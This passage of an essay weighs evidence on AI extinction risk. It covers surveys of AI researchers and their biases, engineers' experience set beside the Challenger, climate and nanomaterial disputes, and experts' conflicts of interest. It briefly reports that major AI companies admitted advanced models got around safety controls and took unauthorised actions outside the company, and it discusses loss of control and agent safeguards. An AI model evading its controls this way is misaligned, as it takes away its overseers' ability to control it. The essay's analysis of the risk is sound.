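The last two rows each cover part of what the second row covers. A disaster within 100 years is less likely than a disaster at any time, and the answers were accordingly lower. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause such a disaster, because people could also deliberately use it to kill or dominate others. Yet respondents who read about loss of control gave slightly higher answers than those who read the general question. The gap between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance, but the general question should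 have had the higher answers. Naming a cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine, which could explain the difference.

The medians make this gap look bigger than it is. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose 7% or 8%. The median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more.

The same thing happened between 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round, which took place in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. On the general question, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, according to Portfolio, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three extinction questions, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 (from the table above) to 51%, and this shift of fewer than five people in a hundred was enough to double the median.

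That shift is probably too large to be chance, though the two rounds are not perfectly comparable. The 2024 round had 2,052 replies, and AI Impacts removed almost a quarter of them because those people had received the invitation by mistake.

The median also doesn't show how widely the researchers disagree. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is fair for the probability of catastrophe, but too strong for AI risk in general. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016.

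Newspapers often wrongly shorten the survey's result to a "10% chance of extinction". Grace notes that the questions also cover permanent disempowerment, and that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. Some wrote comments about disasters that would leave people alive. Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total.

### Who did not answer

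In 2023, 85% of the people invited to take the survey did not, and in 2024 about 90% did not. A reader of an AI Impacts post objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have bothered to open the survey. If so, the published figures overstate how worried researchers are.

Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 people who responded to their survey in 2023 and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list.

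These differences affect the results in different directions. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so including more of them would probably lower the figures a little. People in Asia also responded less often than average, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave higher risk estimates. Seniority made little difference. The effect of the missing industry staff is harder to assess, but they may expect faster progress than academics. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

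A comparison of jobs and citations can't show whether worried people were more likely to reply than unworried people with the same job. Some safety specialists were keen enough to write and ask whether their colleagues had received an invitation. But there can't have been many safety specialists among the respondents, since only 10.3% reported "a great deal" of thought about smarter-than-human machines. If all of those people were safety specialists and all gave at least 10% on the general question, removing them would lower the share giving at least 10% from 47% to 41%.

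Other people refuse because they object to the survey itself. In 2024 AI Impacts offered a link where people could explain why they were not taking part. Only 12 of the almost 20,000 people invited used it. Two of the 12 said one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

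Grace doubts that as many as a tenth of non-respondents refuse for reasons like these, but thinks the effect would be small even if they did. A rough calculation supports this. A tenth of the non-respondents in 2023 would be about 1,570 people, or 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them put the risk below 10%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share of researchers putting it at 10% or more would fall from 47% to 43%.

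A general tendency for worried people to reply would matter more. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the median researcher would be noticeably less worried than the survey suggests, but 31% of the field would still see at least a one in ten chance of an extinction-level outcome.

The bias was probably smaller than that in 2023. The invitation did not mention risk, and the $50 gave people a reason to take part even if the topic bored them. People who had thought little about the subject, and so were unlikely to have joined out of concern, had the same median answer as the whole group, 5%. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, so few could have left when the questions turned to extinction.

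The last of these defences does not work for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished. That year 48% gave extremely bad effects a probability of at least 10%, compared with 38% a year later. The average probability of extremely good effects also fell. The figures would look roughly like this if people who expected nothing dramatic had been giving up halfway through the 2022 survey, but AI researchers may also have changed their minds after a year in which millions of people started using chatbots. The median for extremely bad effects was 5% both times, so the drop-outs probably didn't create that result, but the other 2022 figures deserve less trust.

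### What worries AI researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reject the practice of asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that AI Impacts treats its survey respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its questions hide how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. They also point out that the organisation has a particular interest in existential risk.

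The published results show enormous disagreement, which is hard to square with the complaint about variety. The complaint about the questions is stronger, because asking 2,778 people for the probability of extinction will produce many estimates, even from people who had never thought of the subject in those terms.

O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They sent their survey to almost 100,000 people who had posted papers on AI to a preprint archive, where researchers share work before journals review it. This group is broader than the conference authors because it includes social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who use it. The survey ran in June and July 2024, a few months before the latest AI Impacts round, so changes in AI are unlikely to explain the difference in results.

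The researchers read all 3,718 answers and sorted them into categories. An answer could go into as many as three.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

The 3% is far below the AI Impacts figures, but even the most common worry in the table reached only 10.6%. The result also depends on how the researchers drew their categories. "Alignment and control" covers fears that AI will not follow human values or stay under human control, and many safety specialists expect a catastrophe to begin this way. Combining it with existential risk would give at most 7%, about the same as jobs. But not everyone in the alignment category was thinking of a catastrophe, and one person was worried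 about people using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it served their interests.

Both surveys have missing replies, but the problem is bigger for O'Donovan and colleagues, who offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%, because they are counting different things.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
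| Opened or started the survey | 18% | 8% |
| Finished it | 14% | 5% |
| Included in the results | 15% | 4% |

Grace also criticises O'Donovan and colleagues for leaving out about 20% of the completed questionnaires. They say those respondents had not ticked a consent box. AI Impacts left out a similar share of its own replies in 2024, also for a reason unrelated to respondents' opinions, so this objection is weak.

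### How both results can be true

Suppose a surveyor asks a homeowner what worries her most about her house. She says the damp in the back bedroom, because she can smell it and the repair will cost £3,000. If the surveyor then asks how likely the house is to burn down while she lives there, she might say 1%. Both answers are truthful, even though a fire would be far worse than the damp.

AI researchers, too, may not worry about a risk in proportion to how likely they think it is. Imagine a hundred of them who all put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 10%, but 97 worry most about something else, perhaps because it is already happening or because they can do something about it. Their median estimate would be 10%, but if they were surveyed about their greatest worry, only 3% would name existential risk. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.5% might still worry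 about it more than anything else because so much is at stake.

The experts in the MIT study answered both kinds of question. Those who rated AI with dangerous capabilities, who were better informed about it than the rest of the panel, gave it an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the highest of the 24 risks. But when everyone on the panel named their three greatest concerns, only 21.6% included it, according to IDM.

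AI Impacts' own 2023 survey could have produced headlines much like those about O'Donovan's. Some respondents rated how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly chosen goals came seventh. On another question, 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research.

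Researchers can also be optimistic about AI while thinking the risk is fairly high. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

The open answers show that extinction is not what most AI researchers think of first, which is useful to know when a few famous scientists appear to speak for the whole field. But O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they conclude from these answers that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, because we can't tell from a person's greatest worry what they think of other risks.

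A sceptic could interpret the 3% differently. If researchers really believed there was a 10% chance of losing the whole human future, surely more of them would mention it when asked what worried them. Perhaps they have no settled belief about it and simply give a number when surveyed.

There is some evidence that such numbers can be very unstable. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues describe, some college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI as a percentage. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", which gave estimates lower by a factor of almost a million.

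Grace replies that people who think the risk is one in a million, but feel they have to enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents chose 10% or more, which is hard to explain as an attempt to write a tiny number. AI researchers are also more used to numbers than most college graduates. These points are reasonable, but they don't show that researchers would give the same answers after seeing the lightning example. AI Impacts could find out by using the "1 in X" version for a random half of its next sample.

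Researchers' estimates certainly depend on wording in other cases. In the 2024 round, they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same odds for every occupation by 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, at least one of these dates can't be taken at face value.

### Surveys that ask what is plausible

Some surveys ask whether people agree with a statement, instead of asking for a probability or an open-ended answer. A 2022 survey asked researchers who had published at conferences on computational linguistics (how computers process language) whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

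This became a popular statistic, but "plausible" is vague. One person might use the word for a 1% chance and another only for a chance above 30%, so two researchers with the same estimate could give opposite answers. Agreeing with the statement also does not mean expecting extinction, since a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors. Only 327 people answered, out of a target group of 6,323, and they did so before the current generation of AI systems existed.

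Wording matters less when a survey repeats the same question, because it can't explain a change in the answers. But the results may still not be comparable if different teams run the surveys. A 2019 survey of authors at the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022 asked how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be. The median probability given to extremely bad effects was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys before and after it. Either opinion shifted and then shifted back, or the surveys differed in some way, such as who replied.

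A more recent poll has the same problem with vague words. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a survey by the technology site Cybernews of 103 researchers who had published on AI. In October 2026, 30% of them called it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% called it somewhat plausible, and 8% said it was not plausible at all. Almost half nevertheless expected AI's long-run effects on humanity to be good, and about 10% expected them to be extremely bad.

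These answers are almost two years newer than those in the latest AI Impacts round, which matters because the field changes so fast. But a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if everyone replies, and a "major risk to humanity" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction. The poll is reasonable evidence that many AI researchers now take dangerous self-improving systems seriously, but it can't show whether their estimates of the probability of an extinction-level outcome have risen since 2024.

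## Engineers and people in adjacent industries

Many people who know a technology well never publish a paper about it, so surveys of researchers miss them. Engineers and technicians see things a university researcher may not know about, such as how a system breaks down in ordinary use, which safety rules people skip when a deadline is close, and how much time and money each safeguard takes.

Practitioners learn mostly from systems that already exist, but the dispute over AI is largely about systems that nobody has built yet. Older disputes over spaceflight, climate and nanotechnology help show when practical experience is a good guide and when it misleads.

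### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated, and described what he learned in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew as high as about 1 in 100, while NASA's managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

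The engineers' estimate was much closer. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights by 2005, according to a New York Times figure quoted in *The numerology of risk in space flight*. If the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two shuttles in that many flights would be 31%, and if it were 1 in 100,000, the chance would be less than one in a million. The comparison is slightly biased towards the engineers, because Feynman spoke to them after the accident, while the NASA document he quoted as defending a low figure was written before it, in February 1985.

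Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, based his estimate on flight records rather than impressions. He counted nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that lifted the shuttle, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew.

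The managers had experience too, but the shuttle's 24 safe flights before the accident were very weak evidence for their figure. A run that long was 79% likely even if the engineers were right.

There had also been a warning on those flights, when hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints, in one case by a third of the seal's radius. An experiment had shown that a seal would fail only when the damage was three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman answered that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

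### How rules change in use

Feynman found NASA's standards had slipped in other places. Originally, two samples of an engine part had to run for twice the permitted time without failing, and aviation regulators counted any crack as a failure. When blades in one of the shuttle's fuel pumps cracked, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the new limit became 1,375 seconds. Defenders of the change then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure. Feynman thought engineers could not meet both the original standards and the launch schedule, so people adjusted the standards, often with arguments that sounded logical.

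People also bend rules for small conveniences. *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (Johansson and Boholm, 2017) describes a laboratory where one rule required gloves for handling test tubes and another banned gloves at the keyboard of the measuring machine. Changing gloves for each of several dozen samples was impractical, so the toxicologists wore one glove and called this "the Michael Jackson". Changing a sample took both hands, so they handled possibly toxic particles with a bare hand, although an outsider who had read only the safety rules would have thought they were protected.

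Some teams do keep to their standards. A separate group checked the shuttle's software, treating the programmers as opponents and testing each program as if they were its customers. Feynman considered this work excellent, but managers had recently suggested cutting the expensive tests because they found so few errors. He advised the managers to save money by asking for fewer software changes instead.

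### Weather forecasters and the climate

Television weather forecasters work with the atmosphere every day, but for years they doubted human-caused warming far more than climate scientists did. CJR's *Hot Air* (2010) describes a survey by Kris Wilson, a journalism lecturer and former TV weatherman. Of the 121 forecasters who replied, 29% agreed that global warming was a scam, and only 24% believed that humans had caused most of the climate change of the previous half century. At about that time, 97% of climate specialists called human activity a significant cause of warming.

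Inside Climate News' *Why Don't TV Meteorologists Believe in Climate Change?* gives three explanations, though researchers had not yet surveyed forecasters about their reasons. The first is that forecasters distrust climate models, as about 75% of those on TV did, because their own weather models are so often wrong. Small errors in today's measurements grow quickly, and few weather forecasts are accurate beyond a week. One forecaster told CJR that he would run five models and get five different answers.

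A climate model predicts long-term averages rather than the weather on a particular day. Nobody in London can say in January whether 14 July will be hotter than 13 July, but everyone knows July will be hotter than January. Long-term warming depends on how much heat the planet absorbs and gives off, and the small errors that ruin a weekly forecast hardly affect that balance.

The second explanation is training. Only about half of TV forecasters had a degree in meteorology, and even those who did might never have taken a course on climate. The American Meteorological Society certified forecasters without testing them on climate science. Many still trusted their own judgement. When Wilson asked which source on climate change they trusted most, "myself" was the third most common answer, after the society and "no one". The third explanation is politics, since American views on climate follow party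 loyalty even among people with scientific training.

Forecasters' views later moved towards those of climate scientists. Perkins, Timm and colleagues tried to survey every TV forecaster in the United States in 2015, 2016 and 2017 (*Broadcast Meteorologists’ Views on Climate Change*, 2020). By 2017, 95% said the climate was changing. Of those, 49% thought the change was mostly human-caused and another 21% thought human and natural causes contributed about equally. The size of the shift is uncertain because the earlier surveys used different questions and samples, and only 22% of forecasters took part in 2017.

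In the 2016 round, 21% of forecasters said they had changed their position in the past five years, and 82% of those had become more convinced that humans were changing the climate. Their reasons included new peer-reviewed research (62%), greater certainty among scientists (49%) and the influence of particular climate scientists (47%). These reasons came from specialists rather than from forecasting the weather, so the forecasters' later agreement adds little independent evidence for human-caused warming. Their earlier doubts were also weak evidence against it.

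### Making nanomaterials and testing them

Nanotechnology uses particles so small that a thousand or more could fit across a human hair. Maria Powell, then at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, interviewed scientists who develop these particles, along with toxicologists and public health scientists, and published the results in 2007. The developers generally saw little or no new risk, while the other scientists thought there might be some. According to Physics Today's *The larger world of nano*, the physicists and chemists Powell interviewed were frustrated that people considered their work new and risky when it had been going on for years.

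The anthropologist Mikael Johansson saw a similar split during two years of fieldwork in Sweden and California, where he interviewed 74 developers and 29 toxicologists. Developers often spoke fondly of their materials, and one compared carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, to a dress that everyone wants to own. The toxicologists watched particles kill cells, and one had started wearing a mask to handle nanoclay after seeing under an electron microscope that the ordinary-looking material was full of sharp needles. Both groups had the same kinds of laboratory safety rules, so the developers were not simply more careless.

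The toxicologists disliked being asked whether nanomaterials in general were dangerous, because the answer depends on the material, the dose, and the size and shape of the particles. The main worry about carbon nanotubes was their resemblance to asbestos. Johansson heard a scientist raise it at a conference in 2004. At the time, people who made nanotubes in the laboratory wore no protective equipment.

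Evidence has since supported that worry for some nanotubes. *Some Nanomaterials and Some Fibres* (2017), from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, found sufficient evidence that one type causes cancer in laboratory animals, but inadequate evidence about cancer in humans. The European Union has classed certain fibre-shaped nanotubes as carcinogens since May 2026, according to the Nanotechnology Industries Association. JD Supra (2021) reported that the proposal behind that decision left out thinner nanotubes, which tangle and so probably don't behave like asbestos fibres.

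The developers' years of good health were weak evidence of safety, because cancers caused by asbestos usually take decades to appear. The toxicologists had more relevant experience, since their field grew out of research on asbestos and miners' lung disease. But they saw harm partly because they were looking for it, and dead cells in a dish can't show how many workers will fall ill. Powell's contrast also doesn't hold for every scientist who works with nanotechnology. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* describes another survey from the period, in which scientists worried more than the public did about unknown effects on health and the environment.

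### The resemblance rule

These cases suggest that practical experience is evidence about a disputed failure when the practitioner has seen failures that happen in a similar way. Ullian's rockets had no crew, but they could fail in the same ways as the shuttle's boosters. The weather forecasters studied the same atmosphere as climate scientists, but the errors they knew best came from a source that has little effect on projections of long-term warming.

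Resemblance between a disputed risk and the problems practitioners usually handle matters because it makes their experience depend on whether the danger is real. A badly designed rocket booster leaves eroded seals that engineers can find. But carbon dioxide can warm the planet for a century without making weather forecasts less accurate, and a nanotube that causes cancer after thirty years looks harmless in the laboratory today. Weather forecasters and nanotube developers would therefore have had much the same experience whether or not the danger was real.

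A rule will fit the cases that suggested it, so it needs testing on others. This rule works for two of Kahneman and Klein's examples. The nurses had seen many infected babies, but the firefighters had never seen a fire like the one in the skyscraper.

The shuttle's main engines are a harder test of the rule. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made them, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. All of them knew engines of this kind, so all their opinions would count as evidence under the rule, yet their estimates differed by a factor of up to 200.

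The flight record does little to settle which estimate is right. Neither of the two shuttle losses was caused by a main engine. The chance of 113 flights without such a loss is 99% on Rocketdyne's figure, 69% on Marshall's, and between 10% and 32% on the independent engineer's. So the rule can identify people with relevant experience, but they may still misjudge the probability, as NASA officials did when they saw the eroded seals and were reassured by them.

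It therefore makes sense to ask practitioners what failures they have seen, and how many opportunities for failure there were, before asking them for a probability. One engineer who has seen a safeguard fail can show that such failures happen, while a hundred who have never seen it fail show much less unless the failure had time to occur and they would have noticed it.

### What surveys of AI engineers ask

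Nobody seems to have published a good survey from 2025 or 2026 of how likely software, machine-learning or security engineers consider an extinction-level outcome. The closest is Field's survey of 111 AI experts, which included a category for engineers and researchers in industry. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field gives averages for each group.

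| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

People in industry were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but they were slightly less confident than academics that people could always turn a misbehaving AI off. They also disagreed most strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time. These differences may be due to chance, because the averages imply that only about 14 people from industry answered. If one of them had switched from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the group's average would have risen by 0.29, almost the whole gap with academics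 on the first statement. The category also combined people who train models with people who only use them.

Larger surveys ask engineers about their work. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) presented answers from 1,048 people who build products with AI, including engineers, founders and product managers. Many were experienced programmers but new to AI. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (Amplify Partners, 2026), from the investment firm that ran the survey, found that 51% of those with more than ten years in software had worked with AI for three years or less. Of all respondents, 59% feared that AI-written code would cause long-term problems, and 67% expected a leading company to declare within five years that it had built artificial general intelligence. The published results include nothing on extinction or catastrophe.

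Surveys of security professionals have the same gap. *9 in 10 Cyber Leader Think Mythos Will Increase Cyber Risk* (Greenberg, 2026) reports a poll of 141 people at a London trade show in June 2026. Most expected advanced systems such as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, to increase cyber risk overall. A security company ran the poll, and visitors to a trade show are not a random sample of the profession. The SANS Institute, a security training company, ran a larger survey on how well AI tools worked. WICPA's *Survey* (2026) reports that 63% of practitioners had found significant shortcomings in how the tools detected and responded to threats, up from 45% a year earlier.

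National security professionals are another adjacent group. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 of them in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. It reports that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. This result doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone who would tolerate a 0.1% risk and estimates it at 0.2% gives the same answer as someone who would tolerate 10% and estimates it at 20%.

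### People who use models and people who train them

An engineer who builds a booking service on another company's model and an engineer who trained that model may both call themselves AI engineers, but they have seen different parts of the problem.

| Part of the risk question | People who use models | People who train models |
|---|---|---|
| How current systems fail | Mistakes in real work, with real customers | Mistakes in training and testing, including by unreleased models |
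| Whether safeguards last | Whether colleagues keep checking what the AI does | Whether training removes unwanted behaviour, and whether tests detect it |
| How fast abilities improve | Each new model after its release | Each new model before its release |
| Whether a far more capable AI would escape control | Not seen | Not seen, though they may see early signs in weaker models |

Users have good evidence about how quickly companies hand over control to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In Yaron's survey, the share of people building with agents who let the agents change data rose from 52% to 89% in a year. The main safeguards were asking a person to approve actions and restricting what agents could do. Amplify Partners calls these measures fairly primitive and notes that there is no consensus on how to control agents. Respondents complained most often that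 agents made things up or lost track of the task. For 40% of respondents, cost regularly limited how ambitiously they used AI, so many would probably notice the price of any further safeguard.

All this is relevant to whether companies would deploy a dangerous system without adequate controls, but much less relevant to whether such a system would seek power. A programmer whose agent has deleted the wrong file a dozen times has seen incompetence, which is different from a capable system working against its owners. If an agent has never caused trouble, that is good evidence about similar agents doing similar jobs, but not about much more capable ones.

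There is no representative survey of people who train models. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list from 28 July, has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The total later passed 1,300 (Fortune, 2026). This shows that more than a few employees are concerned, but the list includes only people who agree with the letter. It also doesn't separate people who train models from other staff, or record how likely signatories think a disaster is. Employers' interests may also affect who signs.

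Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that more senior staff at AI companies are generally more concerned (The Washington Times, 2026). If so, it may be because they see more of what the newest models do, or because worried people stay longer or win promotion at companies that take the danger seriously. We can't tell from one insider's impression which explanation is right, or even whether the pattern exists.

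Some staff have now seen failures that partly resemble the disputed risk, loss of control. Marks noted that major AI companies have admitted that advanced models got around safety controls and took unauthorised actions outside the company. Engineers who investigated these incidents know things about this risk that no survey of academics would reveal, such as how the model got past the controls and how long it took anyone to notice.

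Engineers who stop a model in time could still draw the wrong conclusion, as NASA's officials did from the shuttle's eroded seals. Stopping it shows that the safeguards worked once, but doesn't establish a safety margin unless the engineers understand why the model behaved that way and how much further it could have gone. The comparison with the shuttle is limited, because NASA's engineers knew that a seal that burned through could destroy the vehicle, whereas nobody has yet seen an AI incident grow into a permanent loss of human control.

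## Experts with something to gain or lose

The people who know most about the newest AI models work for the companies that sell them, and many of those who know most about the risk earn their living by studying it. An outsider who ignored everyone with a stake in the answer would have few well-informed people left to ask, so it is more useful to work out how a stake affects an expert's opinions.

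### What a stake can change

If a ski resort loses money whenever it closes a slope, and its guides all say the avalanche risk is low, the resort's interests could have affected their answer in three ways. The guides may *believe* the slope is safe because people whose wages depend on open slopes look harder for mistakes in an alarming snow report than in a reassuring one. Some may privately think it is unsafe but *say* otherwise to keep their jobs. Or the resort may *hire* relaxed people while nervous ones leave, which would make the group too relaxed even if every guide were honest.

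An anonymous survey would remove most of the pressure on what the guides say, but not the other two effects. To detect those, as with safety specialists, we need evidence of what people believed when they started and of who left or never got the job.

An expert's stake in a question makes some of their statements weaker evidence and others stronger. Suppose a guide would report danger on 60% of dangerous slopes but only 2% of safe ones, because false alarms annoy the resort. A warning from the guide is then 30 times as likely on a dangerous slope as on a safe one, and it raises an outsider's estimate of the danger from 10% to 77%. Someone who sells avalanche barriers might report danger on 95% of dangerous slopes and 60% of safe ones. The same warning from the seller raises the estimate from 10% to only 15%.

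This works only if the outsider has identified the interest correctly. If the guide also sells private tours on another mountain, a warning about this one helps that business. Much of the argument about AI companies is over whether their warnings are like those of the loyal guide or the guide with tours to sell.

### Toxicologists and their employers

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, a short version of a 1992 paper, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic report a survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. Members who worked in industry considered chemicals more benign than members in universities and government did. They were also somewhat more confident that animal tests in general predict effects on people. But when a test was said to show that a chemical caused cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others that the result applied to humans.

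Trusting animal studies except when they link a chemical to cancer resembles rejecting a test only when its result is unwelcome. Some doubt about positive results is reasonable, though, because researchers often give animals very large doses, which can cause cancers that smaller doses would not. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, found that 85.5% of 312 British toxicologists thought animal cancer studies overestimated human risk for this kind of reason. About half thought animals' reactions were generally a reliable guide to people's, but only 35% agreed that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans. So only the extra doubt among industry toxicologists needs a further explanation.

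Employers may have influenced the experts' beliefs, but the difference could also reflect whom they hired. In the British survey, respondents in industry (37% of the sample) again had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in universities (26%). Women were also more likely than men to rate 27 of the 29 listed hazards as a moderate or high risk. If industry employed a higher proportion of men than universities did, that alone would have produced some of the gap.

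In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues describe a survey of 150 Canadian toxicologists that linked their technical judgements to their general outlook as well as to their employer and gender. The questions on outlook included whether a high-technology society is important for health. People probably have views on that before their first job, and those who agree may be happier working for a chemical company. Only 14% of the Canadians, or about 21 people, worked in private industry, too few for the survey alone to show much about industry.

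None of this shows which toxicologists were right. Those in industry may have known more about their companies' products, and those in universities may have had funders who preferred alarming results. But an outsider should probably give more weight to an industry toxicologist's warning that a chemical is dangerous than to the same warning from a university toxicologist.

### Physicists and their own collider

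With chemicals, an outsider can at least compare experts who have different employers. That was harder in 2008, when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start its Large Hadron Collider. Critics feared that the collider might create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. A panel made up mostly of CERN physicists reviewed the collider's safety and found no danger.

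The law professor Eric Johnson described the resulting legal problem in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). A judge asked to stop the collider could not check the physics, and most people who could belonged to a profession that had waited years for the machine. Opponents sued in a US federal court in Hawaii, but the judge dismissed the case without ruling on the science. Johnson suggested that courts could examine the people and institutions behind a safety argument, including how easily bias could have affected them.

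The CERN physicists were unlikely to be lying, since a disaster would have killed them too. Wishful thinking was a more realistic worry, and so was selection, because someone who thought colliders might destroy the world would not have chosen to build one. The physicists' main argument was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on the Earth and other bodies for billions of years. Astronomers with no connection to CERN could check this, so outsiders did not have to rely on the physicists' good character.

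The philosopher Toby Ord, with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, raised a different difficulty in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A safety argument may conclude that the chance of disaster is tiny, but the argument itself may be wrong. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. Multiplying those last two figures gives a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the argument's own figure. Refining the argument until it gives one in a trillion would make almost no difference. It would help more to find mistakes, or to add a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. CERN's physicists added independent arguments. An earlier review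 had relied partly on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate, which nobody has observed, and the 2008 review included arguments that would hold even if they didn't.

People tend to check an argument less carefully when they like its conclusion, so an expert with a stake in the answer is more likely to miss a mistake. If the stake doubled the chance of an undetected mistake in this example, it would double the total risk.

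The formula also lowers very high estimates. A safety specialist might argue that the chance of extinction from AI is 90%. If the argument has a 40% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the combined estimate is 56%. A specialist whose reputation rests on the argument may underestimate the chance that it is flawed.

The collider has run for years without harming anyone. That is weak evidence about how well the physicists judged the risk, because the collider would very probably have done no harm even if the danger had been a thousand times greater than they thought.

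### What AI experts stand to gain

Critics have suggested several motives for AI companies' warnings about the dangers of AI. One is publicity, since a product described as a threat to the world also sounds powerful enough to be useful to businesses. Another is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* makes both charges, arguing that talk of danger helps Anthropic promote a share sale and become one of a few approved gatekeepers. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a third suspicion, that companies want to slow a race because it is costing them too much.

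Experts can be sincere and still have a conflict of interest. Dossier's writer thinks most people who warn about AI are sincere. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, agrees in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But he points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums and are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Many of these rivals offer open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind. Strict rules for powerful models could therefore help the companies that are already ahead.

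Others think the warnings are bad for business. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compares them to a door-to-door salesman's admission that his microwave ovens might wipe out humanity. Smith notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. According to *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a blog post from October 2026, AI companies discourage their staff from discussing extinction, mostly through workplace culture. A company that wanted the publicity would presumably encourage such discussion.

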